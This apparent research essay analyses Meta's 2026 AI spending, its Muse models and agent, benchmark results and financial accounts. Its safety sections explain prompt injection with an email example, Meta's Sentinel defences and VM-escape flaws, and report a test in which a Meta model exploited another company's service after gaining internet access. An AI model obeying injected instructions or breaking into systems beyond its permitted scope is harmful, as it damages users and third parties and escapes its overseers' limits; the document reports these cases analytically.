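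Dina reported that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used the term in October 2026 to describe deals in which AI companies finance their own customers. For example, a chipmaker might invest in a lab that promises to buy its chips. If the lab gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses both the value of its investment and the sales it expected. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors and lenders had provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

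These deals can affect Meta even if it isn't part of any of them. The labs most likely to rent its spare compute depend on investors' money, and some of that money comes from companies that sell the labs chips or computing capacity. If investors lost confidence, even a lab with popular products might have to cancel its contract with Meta.

The Bank of England gave a similar warning on 26 November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and says trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest cloud and data centre companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by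 companies with good credit ratings.

The bank also estimated that six companies, including Meta, had a combined exposure of just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the figure includes their debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not an estimate of what they might lose. Meta's commitments at the end of September and its long-term debt at the end of June total about $890 billion. If the bank counted them the same way, Meta accounts for more than a fifth of the combined exposure.

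Neither institution predicted a crash. The Bank of England noted that trouble in one market had so far done little damage in others, and that AI investment had helped the world economy grow. But if that investment fell sharply, the economy could slow and businesses could cut their advertising. Meta could then earn less from its main business, get less for its spare compute and pay more to borrow, all at the same time.

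### Railways and fibre

People who defend heavy spending on AI often compare it to earlier investment booms that left something useful behind. In the 1840s British investors rushed into railways, and Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new lines or companies in 1846 alone. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost roughly two-thirds of their value by 1850. Promoters never built about a third of the approved track, but the rest became a large part of the national network, and trains still run on much of it.

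Recovering 30% looks optimistic compared with the collapse of Global Crossing. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable for the internet, much of it with borrowed money, but by the early 2000s they were using only a small percentage of it. Global Crossing, which had built a network linking several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million.

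The fibre boom is a particular problem for Zuckerberg's argument because prices collapsed even though the internet succeeded. Traffic kept growing throughout the crash, but companies had laid too much cable and engineers kept finding ways to send more data through each strand. AI could likewise succeed while compute becomes cheap, if companies build too many data centres or if new chips and methods do far more work with the same electricity. Plenty of people might still want Meta's compute but not pay enough to cover its cost.

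Chips also make a worse long-term investment than railways or cables. Fibre that lay unused in 2002 was carrying streamed films ten years later, but an AI chip left unused for ten years would be nearly worthless. Meta's losses would therefore depend heavily on how much of the money it had spent on chips rather than on land, buildings and grid connections.

Meta's great advantage over Global Crossing is a profitable business that doesn't depend on renting out its network, so it could probably survive a crash and keep its best sites until demand recovered. It might even buy chips cheaply from bankrupt neoclouds. Facebook, which Zuckerberg founded in 2004, grew up when bandwidth was cheap partly because earlier investors had paid for too much of it.

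## What has the laboratory built, and how good is it?

Meta will need tenants for its data centres only if its own models disappoint. Between April and November 2026 the lab released eight models, counting updates, as well as the Muse agent.

### Personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg set out the lab's aim in a short public letter on 30 July 2025. He expected superintelligence to arrive soon and wanted people to direct it themselves, an aim he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's safety policy for its most powerful models, opens by repeating the idea that people should direct AI "towards what they value in their own lives".

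Zuckerberg returned to the subject in an essay on 10 August 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that he predicted PhD-level tutoring, tools for starting a business and "invention superpowers" for everyone. He wrote that his eight-year-old daughter could already code her ideas.

Zuckerberg also warned in the essay that if a few companies, institutions or governments control the most advanced AI, everyone else will be worse off. He wrote that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so if those labs lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals".

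This exaggerates the difference between Meta and its rivals. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a personal assistant too, and it has far more users than Muse. Meta also sells its models to developers and advertises how well they handle legal and financial work. But whatever Zuckerberg believes about power, a product for individuals suits Meta commercially, because nearly all of its revenue comes from advertisements aimed at individuals.

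Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, asked how Meta or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He thinks Meta's path leads to AI replacing people, and he wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg worries about who will control superintelligence, but giving everyone their own won't help if Aguirre is right that nobody can control it.

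Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI models are important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed. This is a fair objection to Muse in particular, because Meta can change the model, the price or the rules for all users at once, even though millions of people can each direct their own agent.

### Muse Spark

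The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It understands images as well as text, reasons before it answers, and can use tools and coordinate several agents. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it led on some tests of health questions and image understanding but trailed its rivals in coding and agentic work. Those weaknesses mattered because Meta wanted to build a personal agent, and Muse writes software and carries out long tasks for its users.

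Meta said it had rebuilt its training methods. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company also claimed to need far less compute than it had for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits Bosworth's explanation that Llama 4 suffered from a shortage of new ideas. The implications for Meta's spending are less clear, because better methods let it achieve more with each new chip but also reduce the number of chips it needs to reach a given level of performance.

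Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines the results of many tests in its Intelligence Index. Muse Spark scored 52 and came fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026). That was a respectable start for a nine-month-old lab, though Meta had spent billions of dollars on it.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the model beat Google's latest Gemini model on coding and reasoning tests. In the same month Zuckerberg told his staff that the bets on agents had not yet come to fruition, so he evidently wanted more than good test scores.

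### Muse Glimmer and open weights

Meta let people download the weights (learned parameters) of its Llama models, but not those of Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the new model as proprietary, but also reports Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

On the day of the August essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer and that developers can build on. It is less powerful than Muse Spark 1.2, a proprietary model that Zuckerberg said Meta would make available to developers. Muse Wonder, released in October, is also proprietary. Meta gives away the small model and charges for its best ones, much as OpenAI and Google do.

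This policy is hard to reconcile with the essay. If the greatest danger is that a few companies control the most advanced AI, then sharing the strongest models would do the most good. People can run Glimmer at home, but they still depend on Meta for Muse Wonder.

Zuckerberg had allowed for this in the 2025 letter, where he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it made open source. One good reason for caution is that people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and Meta can't take the model back. Another is commercial, since a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI will want to charge for its best work.

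The essay takes a more permissive view of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The US government has promised to stop Chinese companies from doing this to American models. Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would also let competitors learn from Muse, but Meta was still trying to catch up in August 2026, so it probably had more to gain than to lose.

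### The Muse agent

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, on 8 September. Each user gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own browser and storage but runs in a data centre. Sheasha (2026), a software engineer and vice-president at the lab, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent works there in the background and can start "swarms" of smaller agents. Users reach Muse through a phone app or the web, and they can connect it to their email, car, home, Instagram and Facebook. If Meta hasn't built a connection to another service, Muse can often write one itself.

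Wang described a prototype in February 2026, followed by seven months of work on a list of more than 100 capabilities. That fits Sheasha's account, which says Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha said most of the work on the project went into making the agent safer.

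Enthusiasts were already running this kind of agent. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that he had set up his martial arts coaching with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, before Muse worked. He then used the same task to judge Meta's prototypes, which Wang had not known. Meta had to make an agent that worked for people who would never set up their own.

Sheasha said Meta concentrated on training the model to use unfamiliar tools without examples, remember long conversations, follow instructions through many steps, work with other agents, and recognise attempts to trick it. Zuckerberg added on the podcast that Meta had trained its models on a lot of visual data, and that Wang had made this a priority from the beginning.

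### Muse Wonder

Muse Wonder came out on 12 October in two versions, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Both accept text, images, video and audio, and answer in text. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder in their own products. It is also available in Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, but only subscribers to Muse Code can use Muse Wonder Full.

Meta's launch post describes two abilities that matter for a personal agent, Active Memory and Active Focus. Active Memory means carrying information from one conversation to the next and recalling it when relevant. For example, an agent told about a nut allergy in May should remember it when planning a dinner in October. Active Focus means continuing with a difficult task by trying other approaches when something goes wrong. The model is also supposed to ask when it is unsure and check with the user before doing anything important.

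Meta trained both versions at Prometheus, its one-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. It said they were larger than its earlier models, and that it had trained them on long tasks so they could keep working on a software project. Zuckerberg had announced Prometheus in July 2025, months before the commitment of more than $100 billion. Meta may have bought some of the chips with its 2026 budget, but Muse Wonder is mainly evidence about the company's earlier spending.

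Meta described Wonder as the next step on its "scaling ladder". A lab that works this way trains increasingly large models and checks at each step that its methods still work. If the models improve along a steady curve, the lab can estimate how good the next one will be before paying to train it. This may explain why Zuckerberg was excited about the progress at the end of 2025, before he had seen the finished models. But the curve can flatten, and good test scores don't guarantee a popular product.

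The launch post also addresses a common suspicion that developers train AI models to do well on popular tests, and that the models then disappoint on everything else. Meta had faced similar accusations over Llama 4. Its researchers compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks they had concentrated on in the later stages of training and on tasks they had not. They let each model think for different lengths of time and recorded its scores on both groups of tasks.

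Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they had longer to think. But Wonder Full did better on them than its score on the familiar tasks would predict, based on Spark's results. Meta says Wonder Full could apply what it learned more widely because it started from a larger and stronger base model. If so, this would support Meta's bet on compute, since larger base models need more of it. But Meta chose which tasks to call unfamiliar, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

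Muse did not use the new model, Muse Wonder, at first. Meta wrote on 12 October that it would "soon" be available in the app, starting with paying subscribers. The agent that millions of people tried in September must have run on an earlier model, probably a version of Muse Spark. Developers and programmers got Zuckerberg's best models first, although he had promised superintelligence for individuals.

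### Is Muse Wonder a frontier model?

In the week of its release, Wonder Full looked very close to the best model available. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that it scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) also describes the two models as competitive but behind Opus 5.5, and predicts that their prices and Meta's weak support for business customers will hold them back.

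Fifteen days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of its score, which makes it harder for developers to train their models for the tests. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Muse Wonder's score on the new version.

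| Model | Developer | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |

The score of 44 is Muse Wonder's and the 56 from October is Wonder Full's, so the difference does not mean that one model got worse. But Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on the new index, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 50. If the index included Wonder Full, that model scored at most 50 and fell from joint second to sixth or lower in about two weeks because the tests changed. Wonder Full may have benefited from training aimed at the public tests, or the new index may give more weight to subjects in which Meta is weaker.

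"Frontier" was a fair description of Wonder Full when it came out two points behind the leader, but it is generous for Muse Wonder, which is 14 points behind Opus 5.5 on the new index and also trails a model from Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company. Zuckerberg used the name Muse Wonder when he told investors that Meta had launched its first frontier model. Muse Wonder, the version in the app, is weaker than the one that scored 56.

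Muse Wonder may still be better for Meta's purposes than its index score suggests. A quarter of the score depends on science, which matters little to someone who wants help with a lease or an insurance claim. Meta reported leading results on tests of personal and professional agents, memory and coding. But Meta chose those tests, and a neutral comparison of personal agents would be more convincing than either its results or a general index.

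### The cost of running it

Muse Wonder is expensive to use. Artificial Analysis found that at its highest setting it cost $6.95 per task in the index. If ten million people each gave their agent one such task every day, the bill at this price would be about $25 billion a year. Meta's own costs are probably lower than what it charges developers, and most people's requests are easier than the tasks in the index, but the estimate shows why Meta is offering the model to paying subscribers first.

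Meta plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone else. On 9 November it released Muse Ember, which costs $0.14 per task. At that price, the same ten million tasks a day would cost about $500 million a year. Ember was the cheapest model with a score of at least 36, and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost almost three times as much for the same score.

Ember and Muse Wonder both scored 68.1% on AutomationBench-AA, a test in the index's knowledge work category, so the much more expensive Muse Wonder may add little for some of the work an agent does. Ember has less factual knowledge than similar models, and answered only 21.1% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly. It declined to answer 64% of them, so it gave made-up answers only half as often as Haiku. This is a reasonable compromise for a personal agent, which can look up missing facts but could do real damage by acting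 on invented ones.

### How many people use Muse?

Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That was 43 days after the launch, an average of more than 230,000 new accounts a day. About one person in forty in the two countries had an account. On the podcast, Collison said outside reports suggested Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app or agent so far.

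*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) counts accounts as users in its headline. People must at least have opened Muse to create an account, but the figure also includes everyone who tried it once out of curiosity. Osmonbekov also reported Zuckerberg's claim that demand was so high he had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits. This is a better sign of real use, because people were evidently trusting Muse with their money, though Zuckerberg didn't say how many were shopping.

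Meta can also advertise Muse at little cost to the people who use its apps. An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of them every day in the third quarter of 2026. If a start-up reached 10 million accounts in six weeks, that would show people were seeking out its product. For Meta, the number of people who still use Muse weekly after the first month would be a much better measure of its quality, because advertising can persuade people to try an agent that isn't useful.

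### How Meta tests its models

Meta updated its safety policy on the day it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as broader and more rigorous than the last. The policy covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: an AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, it could help with serious cyberattacks, or people could lose control of it.

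Meta first assesses how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. If the model reaches the "high risk" threshold, Meta adds safeguards and tests them. It releases the model once it judges that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". The safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using separate programs to check requests and answers.

The results show the models getting closer to dangerous abilities. In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable for use in Meta's assistant. By July, according to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the updated model, before Meta added safeguards, reached the high-risk threshold in some areas but not for loss of control.

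Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder would reach the threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. This is a more cautious finding than saying the model did reach it. Showing that a model can help with something dangerous is much easier than showing that nobody could get such help from it. Meta judged that with safeguards the remaining risk was moderate or lower in all three areas.

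Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date", meaning the most likely to act as people intended. But when Meta released it, the company had published only a model card, which is a shorter document, and said a full report with more safety tests would come soon. The full report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated the day that model was released. Outsiders therefore had less to check when Meta launched Muse Wonder, the more capable model. Meta also sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether its own model has passed, while Zuckerberg has publicly staked his reputation on releasing it.

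### Giving an agent access to your accounts

An agent that reads a person's email and runs errands needs access to things a thief would want. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an email could contain an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. A person would ignore it, but a model may treat it as a request from its user.

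Sheasha wrote that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that such attacks would sometimes succeed. The agent works in a sealed-off part of the virtual machine and never receives the user's real passwords. Everything it sends externally must go through a separate program called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. These restrictions are meant to limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

This is a sensible design, but it can't remove the risk. Muse has to be able to send emails and buy things to be useful, and a harmful email can look just like an ordinary one. Meta advises people to confirm any irreversible action themselves. It also offers up to $300,000 to researchers who find security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

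An outside researcher soon reported a flaw in Muse that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, and Meta strengthened its safety warning, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) described a flaw that could have let a Muse user out of the virtual machine and into sensitive internal databases at Meta.

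The programme rewards researchers for finding such flaws, so their discovery is partly a success. But both flaws affected the isolation of the virtual machine, on which much of Muse's protection depends. The timing of the second repair suggests that Meta was in a hurry. A user who connects an email account has to trust Meta to keep finding these flaws before criminals do.

### The model that broke into another company

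On 5 August 2026, five days before Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a test. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta said that Irregular, an independent company that tests Meta's models, had made a setup error that gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

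It was the third such incident at an AI company to become public within a few weeks. Meta pointed out that it resembled the earlier ones, which is true but not very reassuring, since the resemblance suggests that the problem is common to the leading models.

Irregular's mistake explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it attacked a real company there. The model may have treated the company as part of the exercise. Developers test hacking skills by asking models to break into computers, and a model may not be able to distinguish a practice target from a real one. In that case, the attack would reflect poor judgement rather than hostile intent, but the company would have suffered the same intrusion.

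The incident matters for Muse because a good agent also has to be persistent. Meta trains its models to look for another way when something blocks them. This helps when a shop's website won't load, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a password or security barrier that the agent has no right to get past.

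## Do Meta's accounts show the spending paying off?

Zuckerberg said "Our investments are paying off" on 21 October 2026, when Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results. Revenue had grown by 26% in a year, to $64.6 billion. But Meta spent more on data centres and chips that quarter than its business generated in cash, and it began selling new shares five days after publishing the results.

### The first three quarters of 2026

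| 2026 | Revenue | Operating income | Capex, including finance leases | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $56.3 billion | $22.9 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter | $60.8 billion | $18.8 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $64.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion |

Operating income fell while revenue rose, but much of the fall was unrelated to AI. In August Meta settled with a group of state attorneys general over its apps' effects on teenagers and recorded a charge of about $9.9 billion. Without that charge, third-quarter operating income would have been $22.9 billion, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That is the same as in the first quarter and 11% more than a year earlier. Without $2.4 billion of other legal charges, second-quarter operating income would have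 been $21.2 billion, up about 4%.

Net profit is a worse guide, because a tax charge and the settlement distort it. It rose from $2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $9.9 billion a year later. Without those two items, it would have hardly grown, from about $18.6 billion to $19 billion. The tax charge was $15.93 billion, which Meta recorded in the third quarter of 2025 when a new American tax law took effect. Meta recovered about half of it in the first quarter of 2026, after the Treasury clarified the rules (Meta, 2026).

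The settlement also obscures how quickly Meta's ordinary costs are rising. Without it, costs were 36% higher than a year earlier, while revenue was 26% higher. Revenue rose by $13.4 billion and costs by $11 billion, so costs rose by about 82 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. A year earlier, costs equaled 60 cents of the average dollar of revenue. Research and development spending rose 67% to $21.7 billion in the second quarter, accounting for more than half of the increase in costs.

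Most of the money Meta has spent on construction and chips in 2026 has not yet reduced its profit. In the first half of the year, its capital expenditure was $50.9 billion, while depreciation and amortisation on everything it owned came to $12.4 billion.

In July, Meta still expected its full-year operating income to be higher than in 2025. After the settlement, it would need about $28.7 billion of operating income in the fourth quarter to achieve that, more than in any of the first three. On the day of the October results, a judge in New Mexico also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Meta plans to appeal.

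### How the spending forecast rose

Meta raised its 2026 capex forecast three times. In April it raised the original range of $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Meta said this was mainly because components cost more, and Dolphin Research's *Meta (Trans)* (2026), a record of the earnings call, mentions memory chips in particular. Much of the extra money would therefore buy the same equipment at a higher price, which makes a good return harder to earn.

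Investors disliked Meta's increase in capital expenditure (capex). The shares fell by 6.8% in the first hour after the announcement, according to South (2026), who covered the results live for the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Revenue had grown by 33% and beaten analysts' forecasts, but South wrote that the capex increase "defines the report". Two weeks later, S&P Global's *Meta postQ snapshot* (2026) also found that higher spending and mixed user trends had "tempered investor sentiment" despite strong advertising.

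In July Meta raised only the bottom of the range, to $130 billion, and in October it raised it again, to $135 billion. This time the shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading. Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, had written beforehand that analysts already expected about $140 billion, over $14 billion more than in April. The new range didn't surprise them, and revenue was $1.3 billion higher than they had forecast. Investors seem to have become used to the spending, at least while sales keep beating expectations. But Otto noted that they still wanted to know how it would produce returns for shareholders.

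Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first three quarters, so it must spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth to stay within its October forecast. Its business has generated about $32 billion to $33 billion in cash each quarter. Even if Christmas advertising raises that to $40 billion, free cash flow will be between minus $9 billion and minus $19 billion.

Meta has not given a capex range for 2027. In July it was racing to add compute over the next two years, according to Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes)* (2026). In October Li said she was still working on the 2027 budget and Meta planned to keep investing heavily.

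Zuckerberg announced one saving. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, will spend less on virtual reality, and he expects its operating loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027. It lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the saving would be a little over $2 billion a year.

### Better advertising

The strongest evidence of a return comes from advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter. Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged an average of 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Those two increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue.

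Li gave analysts some of the reasons on the earnings call, which Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) translates into Chinese in abridged form. She said a change to Instagram made its short videos, called Reels, more relevant to each viewer and raised viewing time by more than 4%. Facebook also introduced a system that borrows ideas from language models, which raised viewing time for its own Reels by 1%. The system labels posts by their meaning and uses the labels to suggest what a person might like, so it can find a good post before many people have reacted to it.

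Even a permanent 1% rise in Meta's total advertising revenue would bring in about $2.5 billion more a year. Companies like Meta usually measure such changes by giving the new version to some users and the old one to others, which is a good way to test a single improvement. But the gains from different improvements can overlap or fade, so nobody can simply add them up. Meta also chose which results to mention.

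Few of these gains seem to come from the lab's models. The systems that choose posts and advertisements are much older than MSL, and Meta had been improving them with AI for years. They run on the same kinds of chips, so part of the capex may well be earning money through them. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta had started testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the recommendation and advertising systems by itself. If that works, the lab could contribute a great deal to the main business, but these were tests of a model released after the quarter ended.

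Revenue also grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025, before MSL had released anything. Keeping up that pace in a larger business is difficult, and AI probably helped. But Li also credited a better economy than a year earlier, more active users and changes to how many ads Meta shows. Meta has not published an estimate of how much of the growth would have happened without the new spending.

### Lower running costs

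Meta has begun using Muse models to work out what posts and videos are about, which other systems did before. Li said the new models did this better in tests covering Instagram, Threads, Facebook and advertising, and that they cost over 80% less per item. This is the clearest financial benefit anyone at Meta has attributed to the lab's own models.

Meta tested the models offline, meaning outside its live services. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) points out that the company did not say whether it had saved any money in practice. Meta also didn't say how much it had been spending on this work. If the amount was small, even an 80% saving would hardly show in accounts as large as Meta's.

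Meta had about 66,000 employees at the end of September, 12% fewer than in June, because its headcount no longer included the 8,000 people it laid off in May. If each of them had cost $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, a figure invented for illustration, Meta would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 2% of its capex for 2026. Not all of that saving could be credited to AI, because Meta made some of the cuts to free up money for AI.

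Meta's total costs are still rising. Li attributed the increase mainly to legal expenses, infrastructure and AI tokens bought from other companies. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers bill for when customers use their models.) Meta was therefore still spending a noticeable amount on competitors' AI several months after releasing its own, though Muse Wonder may since have replaced some of those purchases.

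### New revenue from Muse

Meta has not reported separate revenue or profit for Muse. The app came out about three weeks before the end of the third quarter, so that quarter's results could not have shown much. Meta's apps earned $1.1 billion from everything other than advertising, up 59%, which puts a rough limit on Muse's revenue. Most of that $1.1 billion came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions.

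Zuckerberg told analysts how he expects Muse to make money. Most people will use it for free, and Meta will take a commission from shops when the agent buys something. People who want the best models or a lot of computing power will pay for a subscription, as will businesses. He said that Meta's existing apps bring in hundreds of dollars a year per American user, and that he expects Muse to earn more per person in the long run.

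His early figures are encouraging. About a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day. He also said that retention, the share of people who keep using a product after trying it, was more than twice as high as in the early days of Threads, Meta's rival to X. More than a quarter of users did something related to shopping, and the average order, including travel, was over $200. But Meta supplied all these numbers, and early adopters probably spend more than people who will join later.

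Even good commissions would bring in little at first. Meta has not published its rate, but suppose it receives 3%, or $6 on a $200 order. If 2.5 million people, a quarter of the accounts, placed one such order a month, Meta would earn $180 million a year. To earn the $15 billion a year that Zuckerberg associates with one gigawatt of computing capacity, it would need more than 200 million people placing that order every month. Shops would also have to accept the charge, and analysts asked on the call about friction between shopping agents and online retailers.

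Muse also costs a lot to run, which is why Meta has not launched it worldwide. Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as compute-efficient within a year. If Muse now cost $20 a month per user to run (another invented figure), ten million users would cost Meta $2.4 billion a year. A tenfold improvement would cut that to $240 million, but 100 million users would bring it back to $2.4 billion. Since Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have Muse, greater efficiency will probably let it grow faster without making Meta's total bill much smaller.

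The target looks achievable. Muse Ember, a small model, already costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder at its highest setting, though it is much less capable. Meta is working on other small models that Zuckerberg says will match Muse Wonder.

He was vaguer about profits and did not name a year. He said Muse could become profitable once revenue had grown, and very profitable within a few years if its efficiency kept improving quickly, which he thought likely. According to Eastmoney's summary of the call, AI products will start to bring in additional revenue in 2027 at the earliest, and large-scale sales will take longer. Until then, Zuckerberg wants advertising to pay for Muse's growth.

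Selling the models to other companies might bring in money sooner. Meta has set up an enterprise platform under CJ Desai to sell access to Muse Wonder and later models. Zuckerberg reasons that training a model costs the same however many customers use it, so Meta should sell as much high-margin use as it can. This makes sense if businesses want the models, but Meta has to compete for those customers with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models scored higher on the newest general index.

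### Is Zuckerberg right?

He had made a similar claim three months earlier, in the July earnings release: "The results are already showing." That same month, he told his staff that the bets on agents had not come to fruition. He could have meant both, because in the release he began with how AI was speeding up the core business, while with his staff he was talking about products that did not work well enough yet.

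Zuckerberg's claim that "our investments are paying off" is fair in the same limited sense. Meta's older AI systems are almost certainly helping it sell more advertising at higher prices, and its operating income is still growing if the legal charges are excluded. But he made the claim about Meta as a whole, straight after a sentence about Muse and Muse Wonder, and the accounts contain very little evidence that either has made money.

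The accounts show even less about the commitment of late 2025, because Meta has not finished building much of what it paid for. In January it told analysts that most of its capex would turn into capacity after 2027, according to the headline of Dolphin Research's *META (Follow-up call Trans)* (2026). The revenue Meta reported in October came largely from equipment it had ordered earlier. Negative free cash flow is not proof that the spending has failed, because a company building several years' worth of data centres will have poor cash flow whether or not people eventually want to use them.

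### How Meta compares with cloud companies

Meta's spending is growing about as fast as the rest of the industry's. Otto expected capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, and to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, its spending will grow 94% and make up nearly 18% of that year's total.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing capacity to other businesses, often under multi-year contracts. They report sales from their cloud businesses, so investors can compare what they spend on data centres with what customers pay to use them. Meta uses nearly all its capacity itself. When it buys chips to improve its recommendations, the return is slightly higher advertising revenue, which is hard to separate from the effects of the economy, prices and new users. Investors have to rely on Meta's explanation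 of which part came from AI.

This makes Meta's spending harder to judge, though not necessarily riskier. Cloud companies depend heavily on a few AI labs, while Meta earns its money from a huge number of advertisers, most of whom would keep advertising if one of those labs failed. But a cloud company can sign a customer before it starts building, and Meta had no customers for Muse when it committed the money.

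Alphabet, Google's parent company, has also needed outside money, even though it has a cloud business. In its October filing on the new class of stock, Meta named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had recently raised large sums for AI or soon would.

### Selling shares to pay for AI

Meta spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 but bought none back in the first half of 2026. By October it was preparing to sell shares.

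Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), filed on the day of its results, gives the terms of the new non-voting Class C shares. On 19 January 2027, Meta will give shareholders one Class C share for each share they already own, much like splitting every share in two and leaving the votes with one half. Meta can then sell more Class C shares, pay employees with them or use them to buy companies, while Zuckerberg keeps his majority of the votes.

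Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, reports that a special committee of directors met 33 times over eight months to negotiate the change. The talks must have started around February 2026, soon after Meta made its commitment and before the lab had released a model. In May, managers gave the board forecasts showing that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. So while Zuckerberg planned to finance Muse from advertising, the company was also preparing to raise much more from investors.

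The committee thought that Meta had enough money for its current needs but should act "before competitors saturate various funding options". Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, called the passage "quite the paragraph" on 9 November. Meta had some reason to seek funding early, since it held $82.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of September and was about to spend more than half that amount on capex in a single quarter.

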